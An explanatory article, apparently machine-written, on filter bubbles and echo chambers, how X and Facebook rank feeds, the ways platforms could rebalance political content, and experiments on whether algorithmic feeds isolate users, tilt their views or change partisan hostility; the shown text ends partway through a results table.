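# Should platforms balance the political views their users see? Filter-bubble mitigation and its governance

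## What is a filter bubble, and how could a platform correct one?

A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information that results from a system's personalised selection rather than the user's own choice. The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term in a 2011 book about search engines, news sites and social networks that showed each visitor different material. Most large platforms now personalise what users see, so the companies behind them influence which political views reach which people. A platform could try to correct a bubble by rebalancing, which means deliberately changing its ranking to alter the mix of political views users see, without removing content. Supporters hope this would expose users to opposing views again. Sceptics doubt that bubbles are common, or object to a private company deciding how much of each side a person ought to see.

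### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Personalised news was originally put forward as a benefit to readers. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and build a personal summary. The result, in the passage reproduced in Elon University's *Less Is More*, would be a newspaper "printed in an edition of one". Negroponte called it the Daily Me. He also described a Daily Us for Sunday afternoons, when a reader would rather come across things by chance, and he expected people to move between the two. In another extract in the Elon University collection, he pictures readers controlling a knob that turns personalisation up or down, like the volume on a radio, and a slider that moves "both literally and politically from left to right" to alter stories about public affairs.

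In *Republic.com* (2001), Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, described a danger in the same picture. His shorter essay *Democracy and Filtering* contains the core of the argument. It supposes that everyone could design a communications universe from scratch, taking only football, only conservative opinion, or only the views of vegetarians. Sunstein grants that this would be convenient but argues that people would lose unplanned encounters, such as coming across a story in a city newspaper that they would never have selected, or leaving the television on and catching the start of another programme. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters produce such encounters as a by-product, and Sunstein thinks democracy depends on them. *Disease and Cure?*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, draws out a further requirement, that citizens need enough shared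 experience to have something in common to discuss.

Sunstein also worries about group polarization, psychologists' term for the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking together. Sunstein cites studies from more than a dozen nations, along with the voting records of American federal judges. Republican appointees vote more conservatively when every judge on the panel is a Republican appointee, and Democratic appointees vote more liberally on all-Democratic panels. Sunstein does not consider group polarization harmful in every case, since it probably strengthened the movements against slavery and for civil rights. By the time of *Republic.com 2.0* (2007), Sunstein was using the terms "information cocoons" and "echo chambers" in this warning.

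Critics answered that typical users did not behave like this. A 2001 reply in Boston Review cited Yahoo, AOL and MSN, each of which reached more than 45 percent of the internet audience that March. Their front pages offered news links, chat rooms and advertisements, and so served much the same purpose as the newspapers Sunstein wanted to protect. The objection was good at the time, but it weakened as the portals began to personalise, the change Pariser wrote about.

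Pariser had assumed that Google showed everyone the same results. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he recalled reading a Google blog post about personalised search, after which he and a friend tried the same query and got almost entirely different pages. In his best-known example, which he told in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, two people searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got stock tips. These anecdotes show that results could differ, but not how often they did or whether the differences followed political lines.

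The stronger part of Pariser's case is his comparison with older media. People have always favoured newspapers they agree with, but a viewer who turns on Fox News has chosen a filter and can guess which way it leans. Pariser argues in *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, that people do not choose to enter a filter bubble and usually cannot see it. Each person is also alone in their bubble, while even a golf channel has other viewers. In this account, the company controls Negroponte's knob.

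### Who does the selecting

A filter bubble forms when a system's personalised selection narrows the political views a person sees. Writers often confuse this with other causes of narrow reading. In *Information Diversification*, the Integrity Institute, an association of people who have worked on platform safety, gives "Filter Bubbles" and "Echo Chambers" as alternative names for one phenomenon. The terms are worth separating because an echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, whatever the cause, and that cause may have little to do with an algorithm. Someone whose friends, relatives and colleagues all vote the same way would have a one-sided feed even if the platform showed every post in chronological order. Someone who reads only columnists they agree with has narrowed their reading by choice.

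Pariser's experience illustrates the difference between a filter bubble and an echo chamber. He told New Statesman that he had friends of both political persuasions on Facebook but saw updates only from those he agreed with. On Twitter, which did little personalising at the time, he saw both conservatives and liberals. Since he was using both services, neither his taste nor a lack of conservative friends can explain the gap. This is one man's impression, though, and a Twitter user who followed only allies would have been in an echo chamber without a filter bubble.

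In practice the causes reinforce each other, because ranking systems learn from what users do. Someone who clicks mostly on posts they agree with is shown more of them. The right remedy still depends on which cause dominates. If the ranking is burying opposing posts from a user's own contacts, changing the ranking will make those posts more visible. If the contacts never post opposing views, re-ordering their posts achieves nothing, and the platform would have to bring in material from elsewhere. If the user scrolls past unwelcome posts, the platform can show more of them and they may still go unread.

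Filter bubbles and attempts to correct them both concern exposure diversity, the range of views a person actually encounters, as distinct from the range available. The internet enormously expanded the range available, as Sunstein acknowledges, but what a person encounters depends on the few dozen items they get through in a sitting. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains that most people have more posts waiting in their Feed than they could browse in one session. A post far down the list is available to them, but they are unlikely to see it.

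### How feed ranking works

Feed ranking is the automated selection and ordering of the posts or articles a user sees. Meta's description of Facebook and the 2026 code documentation from X (formerly Twitter) show the same basic design.

The system first gathers candidate posts. On Facebook these are mainly recent posts from the user's friends, Pages they follow and Groups they have joined. X gathers posts from accounts the user follows and searches the whole platform for posts similar to those the user has engaged with. X then discards duplicates, old posts, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

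Statistical models then estimate how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on each remaining post. X's list has fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking and dwelling on the post. It also includes four negative ones: marking the post "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. Facebook uses more than 100 models, which predict comments, clicks, shares and viewing time. It also surveys users about whether posts were worth their time and uses the answers to predict which other posts users would find worth their time.

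The system then combines the predictions into one number. X multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

The unwelcome actions carry negative weights. Finally the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones, with advertisements mixed in.

The weights decide a great deal, and in August 2026 X published the ones it was using. Copying a post's link then counted for 40 times as much as a like, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. They have moved since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the public code from December, gives 0.708 for a like, 20 for copying a link and −55.72 for "not interested". With just those three weights and some invented probabilities, the arithmetic for a user who supports one party might go like this:

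| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of copying the link | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's own party | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.23 |
| City newspaper on a bus strike | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| Praise for the other party | 5% | 1% | 1% | −0.32 |

The formula doesn't refer to politics, but it still produces a partisan order. The last post scores lower than the newspaper story mostly because the user is predicted to be slightly more likely to reject it. That difference of eight in a thousand lowers its score by 0.45 points, while its lower chance of a like takes off only 0.04. A real score adds up many more actions, and a user who enjoys arguing might be so likely to reply to the other party's post that it would rank first. Engagement ranking can therefore bury opposing views or promote the most irritating ones, depending on the weights and the user.

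Companies change those weights often. When Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. By Mick's count, the "not interested" weight on X went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Such changes can alter how much opposing opinion people see, whether or not anyone had politics in mind.

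X's model scores each post independently of the others, so a post's score does not change if the list already holds nine posts from one party. Variety has to come from a later step. X has one for authors, which lowers the scores of further posts by someone who already appears, and Facebook similarly avoids running several posts from the same Page in a row. Both rules vary the sources a user sees, but ten authors with identical politics would satisfy them.

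### Where a company can intervene

A company that wanted to change the political mix could act at several points in this process.

A platform could demote like-minded content, meaning posts from sources that share the user's political leaning. Halving the score of the first post in the table, from 0.23 to about 0.12, moves the post about the bus strike to the top. Praise for the other party stays at the bottom. Demotion alone tends to promote whatever ranked next, which may have no political content. To demote like-minded posts, the company needs to estimate the leaning of each source and each user.

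Inserting posts is more direct. The platform might reserve every tenth place for a post from the other side, or for a general news report, whatever its score. The Integrity Institute lists a version in which platforms add material from trusted partners on topics the user already subscribes to. Facebook's system already inserts recommended posts and advertisements after scoring, so the engineering is familiar. Unlike demotion, insertion also works for people whose contacts all agree with each other. However, users may resent the inserted posts. The Institute warns that people can ignore diversified content or use it as material for ridicule.

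Reducing all political content is a cruder measure. The company ranks every political post lower for every user, so someone who used to see six posts from their own side and two from the other might see three and one. The feed is calmer, with the same ratio between the two sides. The company has to decide what counts as political, but it doesn't need to label posts as left or right. Meta says it continues to test how political content appears on Facebook, without describing the tests.

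A platform can also keep the feed in the same order and show related articles below a post. If a friend claims that a tax bill will ruin small firms, for example, the user might see links to two newspapers that disagree about it. The friend's post reaches as many people as before, but users who never click the links don't benefit.

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved by people who usually disagree. A conservative's post about hospital waiting times that liberals also like would rank above one that only conservatives like. To do this, the company needs a way to tell who usually disagrees with whom.

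The Integrity Institute adds an option that requires no political labels: periodically resetting the profile the system uses to make recommendations. A reset would erase what the system had learned about a user's taste, but it wouldn't change the taste itself or the user's friends.

### Ranking, removal and explicit targets

None of these measures deletes anything. In its documentation, X separates scoring, which sets the order of posts, from filtering, which takes out spam, deleted posts and violent material. Meta likewise distinguishes between objectionable content it removes and content it ranks lower. A demoted post stays on its author's page, and Facebook users can still find it in a separate tab that shows the newest posts first.

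Demotion and removal are distinct in principle, but a steep enough demotion has the same effect on exposure as removal because users rarely scroll far enough to see the post. The author may never learn of the demotion. X now gives some users some of this information. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* in August 2026 that people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing how X's ranking system treated their posts and account.

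Rebalancing is a governance problem because every ranking distributes attention, so there is no neutral order to depart from. Sorting by time favours whoever posts most often, and sorting by predicted engagement favours whatever gets a reaction. Pariser complained that people find it easy to "like" a story about someone surviving cancer and hard to "like" the war in Libya, so a feed built on likes will underplay the war. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from its system, but somebody at X still decides that a copied link counts for more than a like.

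When a platform ranks posts by engagement, the political mix in users' feeds is a by-product that the company can say it never chose. Rebalancing makes that mix an explicit target. The company has to define which sources lean which way, who counts as an opponent, or how much politics is too much, and then defend its answer to people who dislike it. This has some benefit, since outsiders can criticise a stated target more easily than a by-product. But it also gives the company a new power, because it could use the same controls to move a million feeds in a direction other than balance.

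The Integrity Institute thinks companies seldom try because diversification goes against users' preferences and therefore against market incentives, so it suggests that legislation might be warranted. In *The Filter Bubble*, a short text with the same title as the book, Pariser asked companies to take far more responsibility for what their algorithms leave out and to let people adjust their own filters. These requests can conflict, because a user given Negroponte's slider may push it all the way to one end, and the company then has to decide whether to leave it there.

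## Do platform feeds isolate people politically or tilt what they see?

Critics of political feeds usually make one of two complaints, and often conflate them. The first is isolation, where personalisation surrounds each user with similar views. The second is platform-wide tilt, where the ranking system tends to favour one political side across all users. A platform can have either problem without the other. If a platform has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and a ranking change shows them only posts from their own side, users are completely isolated but neither side gains overall. If the change instead adds five conservative posts to every user's daily hundred, the platform has a tilt, but its liberal users become less isolated.

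Isolation and tilt call for different corrections. To reduce isolation, a company shows each user more diverse political views, for instance by demoting like-minded content, which shifts liberals' and conservatives' feeds in opposite directions. To reduce a tilt, it shifts everyone's feed in the same direction. Isolation is also easier to notice, since a user can see that everyone in their feed agrees. Detecting a tilt requires comparing many feeds with a baseline, and researchers have used several baselines.

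### Early doubts about isolation

The first systematic reviews were sceptical about isolation. *Should We Worry about Filter Bubbles?*, published in 2016 by Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and five colleagues, found little evidence that personalised selection was doing harm. Few news sites personalised much at the time, and most people still got news from several places. The reviewers warned, however, that problems could arise if personalised news became people's main source. Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, went further in his 2019 book *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* He argued that scholars had never properly defined "filter bubble", and that users of search engines and social media tended to see a wider range of sources than non-users. He thought it more useful to ask why people reject the opposing views they do see.

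Some of the sceptical account has held up. Later studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations found little evidence of filter bubbles, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Facebook fits the account less well. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues studied which political news American users saw there during the 2020 election, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) summarises their result as asymmetric ideological segregation. Some of the news was seen almost entirely by conservatives. Segregation rose at each step from the stories users could have seen, to those the feed showed them, to those they engaged with, so both the ranking and the users' own choices seem to have contributed. Like-minded sources supply a large part of what people see on Facebook. None of this work settles whether a platform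 favours one side for everybody.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers outside a company can seldom alter its ranking system. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe the usual substitutes, including automated accounts, browser extensions, simulations and occasional partnerships that platforms grant to a few academics. Gauthier and colleagues had a simpler option because in 2023 X let every user choose between a chronological feed ("Following") and an algorithmic one ("For you"). The researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's cooperation.

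The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the surveys before and after, 3,759 had already been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The study could therefore test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

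Turning on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched gave more weight to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The share of Republican priorities was 42.5 percent among switchers and 37.8 percent among those who stayed, a difference of 4.7 points. Switchers were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the priorities effect runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. But the shift also appeared in an index of all the policy and news questions, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004).

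Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Priorities differed by less than one point between those who left the algorithmic feed and those who stayed on it. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect. Neither switch changed party identification or affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party relative to one's own. The algorithm seems to have changed some people's views on current issues but not their party loyalties. Those people were mostly Republicans and independents. Democrats' views barely moved, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

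### Why switching off did not undo it

The researchers explain the asymmetry by whom people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting, and a language model labelled the posts. Conservative posts were 19.9 percent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3.1 percent more common. Political activists' posts made up about 27 percent of the algorithmic feed, compared with about 22 percent of the chronological feed, while news organisations' posts made up about 11 percent, compared with about 27 percent.

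Some users then followed accounts the algorithm had shown them. After seven weeks, 11.7 percent of those who had switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had not. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. In that feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been using the algorithm. Someone who goes back to the Following tab therefore still sees posts from accounts they found through the algorithm. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed presumably already followed such accounts, and turning the algorithm off did not make them unfollow anyone.

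This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for some steps is weaker than for others. The team could see the follow lists of only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, so the gap in who followed a conservative account comes to about ten people. A finer measure, the conservative share of the accounts each person followed, moved in the same direction. People who seek out a chronological feed may also differ from others, perhaps in wanting more control, and react differently to new material. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

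The experiment shows that X's algorithm, as it stood in 2023, changed some opinions among active American users. It cannot show that the company intended that effect, and Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the feed promoted whatever drew engagement, and that the engaging political content in this setting happened to be conservative. If he is right, the tilt was real but unintended, and the same kind of ranking might favour the left on another platform or in another country. X has since changed the algorithm's weights, so the 2023 figures do not measure the 2026 feed.

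### Isolation and tilt in the same feeds

Gauthier and colleagues also reported how much of the political content in each feed was conservative, separately for Democrats and for everyone else. Their figures make it possible to measure isolation and tilt side by side:

| Conservative share of political posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% | +3.9 points |
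| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 points |
| Gap between the groups | 47.0 points | 44.9 points | −2.1 points |

The gap between the groups is a rough measure of isolation. It was already very large in X's chronological feed, which sorts posts only by time, and the algorithm narrowed it slightly. The algorithm also tilted what both groups saw by showing them more conservative content. Democrats were less isolated in the algorithmic feed, where conservative posts made up about one in eleven political posts, compared with one in nineteen in the chronological feed.

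The algorithm did, however, raise like-minded posts in one category, since each group saw a larger increase in posts from activists on its own side. Years of algorithmic suggestions may also have shaped which accounts users follow, and therefore what their chronological feeds show. Some of that 47-point gap could come from this earlier filtering.

Measurements of tilt also depend on the baseline. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit in which AI agents browsed both of X's feeds, uses the amplification ratio that Ferenc Huszár and colleagues introduced in their study of Twitter. This is the chance of seeing a kind of post in the algorithmic feed divided by the chance of seeing it in the chronological one. For the 2023 feed, the ratio was about 1.20 for conservative posts and 1.03 for liberal posts. But the algorithmic feed, For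 You, also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio mixes the effect of re-ordering posts with the effect of drawing on a larger pool.

### Why a feed would show people what they dislike

Engagement ranking can favour posts that provoke people, because predicted replies raise a post's score. Before the August 2026 study of X, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared its engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side.

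In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024, surveyed them on 19 basic values such as tolerance and dominance, and collected both of their feeds with a browser extension. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to clash with them. The researchers traced the clash to replies, which made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they reply to posts that anger them, and the algorithm then shows them more of those. The pattern was stronger for Democrats.

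This is evidence against the idea that feeds seal people off from opposing views, though a steady supply of infuriating posts is a poor version of the encounters with other views that Sunstein hoped for. The study was observational, so it cannot establish that replying caused the mismatch. It also measured values, not party positions. Epstein told 404 Media that he did not know why Democrats got more such posts. There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company had already dealt with the problem. He wrote that the month before, it had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, that one weight had determined much of what people saw from their opponents.

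### TikTok: both patterns at once

On X, researchers have to separate the algorithm's effects from users' choices about whom to follow. This is easier on TikTok because its "For You" page runs almost entirely on recommendations. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited that page with sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Each week they created new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. An account spent a day watching up to 400 videos aligned with one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. After discarding runs that failed or that TikTok's bot detection shut down, they had 323 runs over 27 weeks and more than 280,000 recommendations.

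TikTok accounts seeded with Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than accounts seeded with Democratic videos did. The Democratic-seeded accounts saw about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side, largely videos attacking Democrats. Both groups saw more of their own side than unseeded accounts did, which is a kind of isolation, but the effect was stronger for Republicans. Democratic-seeded accounts received 27 percent of TikTok's recommendations of videos from Donald Trump's official account, while Republican-seeded accounts received only 15 percent of its recommendations of videos from Kamala Harris's.

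Ordinary popularity is an unlikely explanation for the Republican lean. The earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), compared the real recommendations with 48 simulated feeds that picked videos in proportion to likes, comments, shares, follower counts and similar measures. The real recommendations leaned Republican by about 20 points. Every simulated feed fell well short of that, and most leaned Democratic. However, TikTok also has signals that outsiders cannot see, and one of those could account for part of the difference.

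Sock puppets are good at showing how a system responds to identical behaviour, because researchers control everything the account does. They are worse at showing what people see, since real users swipe past boring videos and follow favourite creators, while these accounts just watched. The results also depend on how the accounts are trained. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), a pilot in which accounts passively watched random partisan videos produced no meaningful political personalisation, so the researchers switched to a selected set of partisan channels. The same paper cites earlier work that attributes 30 to 50 percent of a typical For You page to a user's known interests, with the rest introducing something new, which limits how far TikTok can isolate anyone.

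The election audit was also limited because the team classified videos from their transcripts, which were available for only 23 percent of the unique videos. They found that the partisan mix of videos with transcripts did not differ significantly from that of a large sample without them, but a text classifier cannot detect a purely visual joke.

### YouTube in France: a tilt towards both ends

In a country with more than two large parties, a feed can favour the extremes over the middle. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) tested this on YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. They used bots with no viewing history. Each bot opened YouTube's national news section, watched a random video, let autoplay choose four more, and recorded the recommendations shown alongside. Over 12,000 sessions, the bots collected 1.31 million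 recommendations.

Videos by far-left political figures received 444,116 recommendations and those by far-right figures 150,927, compared with 643 for the centre, 480 for the moderate left and 292 for the moderate right. The extremes received more than 99 percent of recommendations for figures on the left-right scale. They dominated from the first video, before the bots had shown any preference, so personalisation cannot explain this pattern.

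There was also some isolation. The odds that a recommendation was far-left were roughly seven times higher after a far-left video, and the odds that it was far-right were about fourteen times higher after a far-right one (converted from the paper's log-odds). Even so, the overall mix hardly changed over the five videos. A five-video session is also too short to show what happens to a person over months.

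These lopsided totals may partly reflect how Figeac and colleagues classified channels. They labelled the politics only of figures with their own presence on YouTube and counted television channels separately, so an interview with a centrist minister on the broadcaster TF1 would have counted as television. Only two of the most recommended channels belonged to the centre, and politicians such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, were prominent well before the campaign. The researchers say they cannot tell from their design whether YouTube amplified the extremes or just reflected what was available. Separating the two would require a count of everything uploaded. As on X, institutional news lost ground, with recommendations for television channels falling from about 96,000 to 74,000 between the first and fifth steps.

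### When one correction works against the other

A platform acting on this evidence would face a conflict between showing users more of the other side and removing the algorithm's tilt. On X in 2023, showing each user more of the other side would have added conservative posts to Democrats' feeds, where the algorithm was already adding them. Removing the tilt would have cut conservative posts for everyone and pushed Democrats back towards a feed in which one political post in nineteen was conservative. Only adding liberal posts to the feeds of Republicans and independents, while leaving Democrats' feeds alone, would have helped on both counts, and a company seems unlikely to defend that in public.

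Offering a chronological feed, as X does, avoids the argument but doesn't reverse the effects, because users keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. A company also can't rely on an audit of another platform. Members of the team that audited TikTok explained in PsyPost's *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds* that their earlier audit of YouTube in the United States had found a left-leaning tilt. If Bier is right about replies, the pattern on X changed within weeks of a new ranking weight. Any correction for tilt would have to be based on measurements of the platform being corrected, repeated whenever its ranking changes.

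## Does rebalancing a feed change people's attitudes?

Rebalancing a feed may not change what its users think. Since 2018, researchers have tested this by altering what people see on X, Facebook and Reddit, then asking their opinions on political issues such as immigration. They also measure affective polarization, usually with a feeling thermometer. People rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers use either the rating for the opposing party or the gap between the two ratings. Opinions and warmth can change independently. When Gauthier and colleagues turned on X's algorithm, some opinions changed but warmth did not.

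### Paying people to follow the other side

Christopher Bail, a sociologist at Duke University, and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2018. They recruited about 1,650 Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week, and paid a random selection of them to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot ended the month more conservative on policy questions. The shift ranged from a slight 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) among everyone who received the offer to a large 0.59 among those who complied fully. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

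Ro'ee Levy, an economist, found a milder effect on Facebook in a study published in 2021. Levy recruited more than 37,000 American users and offered some of them subscriptions to conservative news outlets and others subscriptions to liberal ones. Those who accepted then saw the outlets' posts in their ordinary feeds. About two months later, people offered outlets from the opposing side felt slightly less hostile to the opposing party, but their opinions on issues had not changed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, put the drop in hostility at 0.96 points on the thermometer, or 0.03 standard deviations.

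*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites Bail and Levy as conflicting evidence on polarization. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Bail measured positions on issues, while Levy found an effect on feelings about parties. A Republican could read a liberal newspaper for two months and feel slightly warmer toward Democrats without changing any opinions about taxes. The studies also used different material. Bail's participants were paid to follow an account that sent them two dozen messages a day from the other side's politicians and campaigners, while Levy's participants could decline what they were offered.

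### Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook

Unlike those two experiments, a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues changed the ranking itself. Working with Meta during the 2020 American presidential election, they ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting Facebook users, cutting the amount of like-minded content in users' feeds by about a third for three months. Users saw more from sources on the other side and a little less uncivil language. The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had registered in advance, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary in *Nature*, concluded that the results show the limits of using feed changes to depolarize people.

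Other experiments in the same project, which gave users a chronological feed or removed reshared posts or political advertisements, also found no effect on polarization. Critics dispute how far Meta's involvement shaped the findings, but the treatments also leave room for doubt. In *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out that the chronological feed made users' content more diverse but also brought in more hate speech and untrustworthy material. Harm from that material could have cancelled out any benefit from the diversity. Nyhan's treatment was cleaner, but it cut content from like-minded sources by only one third, and politics makes up only a small part of what most people see on Facebook. The result doesn't rule out a very small effect, which is what later experiments have found.

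### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues sorted posts by hostility instead of by party because they suspected that earlier researchers had been changing the wrong thing. A post from the other party might be a patient argument about housing or a call to jail political opponents, and an experiment that counts both as "opposing views" mixes two treatments that could have opposite effects.

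The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's "For You" feed on X and reordered it before it appeared. This took about three seconds and needed no help from X. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of opposing partisans, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension flagged posts that expressed at least four. In the three days before the treatment began, about a third of the political posts participants viewed met that standard. These made up roughly one in ten of all the posts they viewed.

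The experiment ran for ten days in July and August 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. In one version, with 727 people, the treatment group's extension pushed flagged posts down the feed. Each post dropped by its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes fell 150 places. The average participant viewed 158 posts a day and half viewed fewer than 94, so most would never reach it. In the other version, with 529 people, the extension inserted extra flagged posts taken from the feeds of other participants in the same party. Control groups in both versions kept their ordinary feeds.

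People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Republicans and Democrats responded alike. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the final version published in *Science* in November 2025, gives the effect as two points in either direction. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of the historical rise in American partisan hostility.

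The comparison is imprecise because the 95 percent confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which on the same scale could mean anything from a few months to nearly six years. It also covers only the size of the change. Nobody knows how long the change lasted, since the final survey came the day after the treatment ended. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effect might dissipate or compound. The effect on emotions faded quickly. Participants in the cleaner feed reported less anger and sadness in surveys that popped up while they scrolled, but not when asked afterwards about the whole week.

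Demotion cut exposure to flagged posts by 91 percent, while insertion raised it by only 23 percent, yet their effects on attitudes were about the same size. Perhaps adding a few hostile posts worsens attitudes as much as removing most such posts improves them. The intervals are also wide enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

Still, this is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Participants' feelings moved in one direction when the researchers added a kind of content and in the opposite direction when they demoted it. Three quarters of participants also noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

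### Five rankers, three platforms, six months

Stray and colleagues extended the browser-extension method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They held a competition for alternative ranking systems, which they call rankers, and had a panel of academics judge the entries. Three winners went into the experiment along with two rankers that the organisers chose themselves. Each worked differently:

- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by how strongly they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as scored by classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped fund the experiment.
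- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same scores but also pushed down insults, threats, moral outrage, scapegoating and similar content.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable. This is bridging-based ranking with a model standing in for the people who disagree.
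- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that cut against party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal voicing doubts about immigration.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, matched to topics the user already saw, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The final sample was 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the presidential election, and just before the inauguration in January.

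Across all five rankers combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combines the thermometer with a question about how comfortable people would be having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of roughly 40. Stray and colleagues equate this with two and a half years of the usual rise. General trust in other people also rose slightly. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change measurably.

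The table shows each ranker's effect relative to the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day on a desktop computer. Bold results are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Positive experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
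| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

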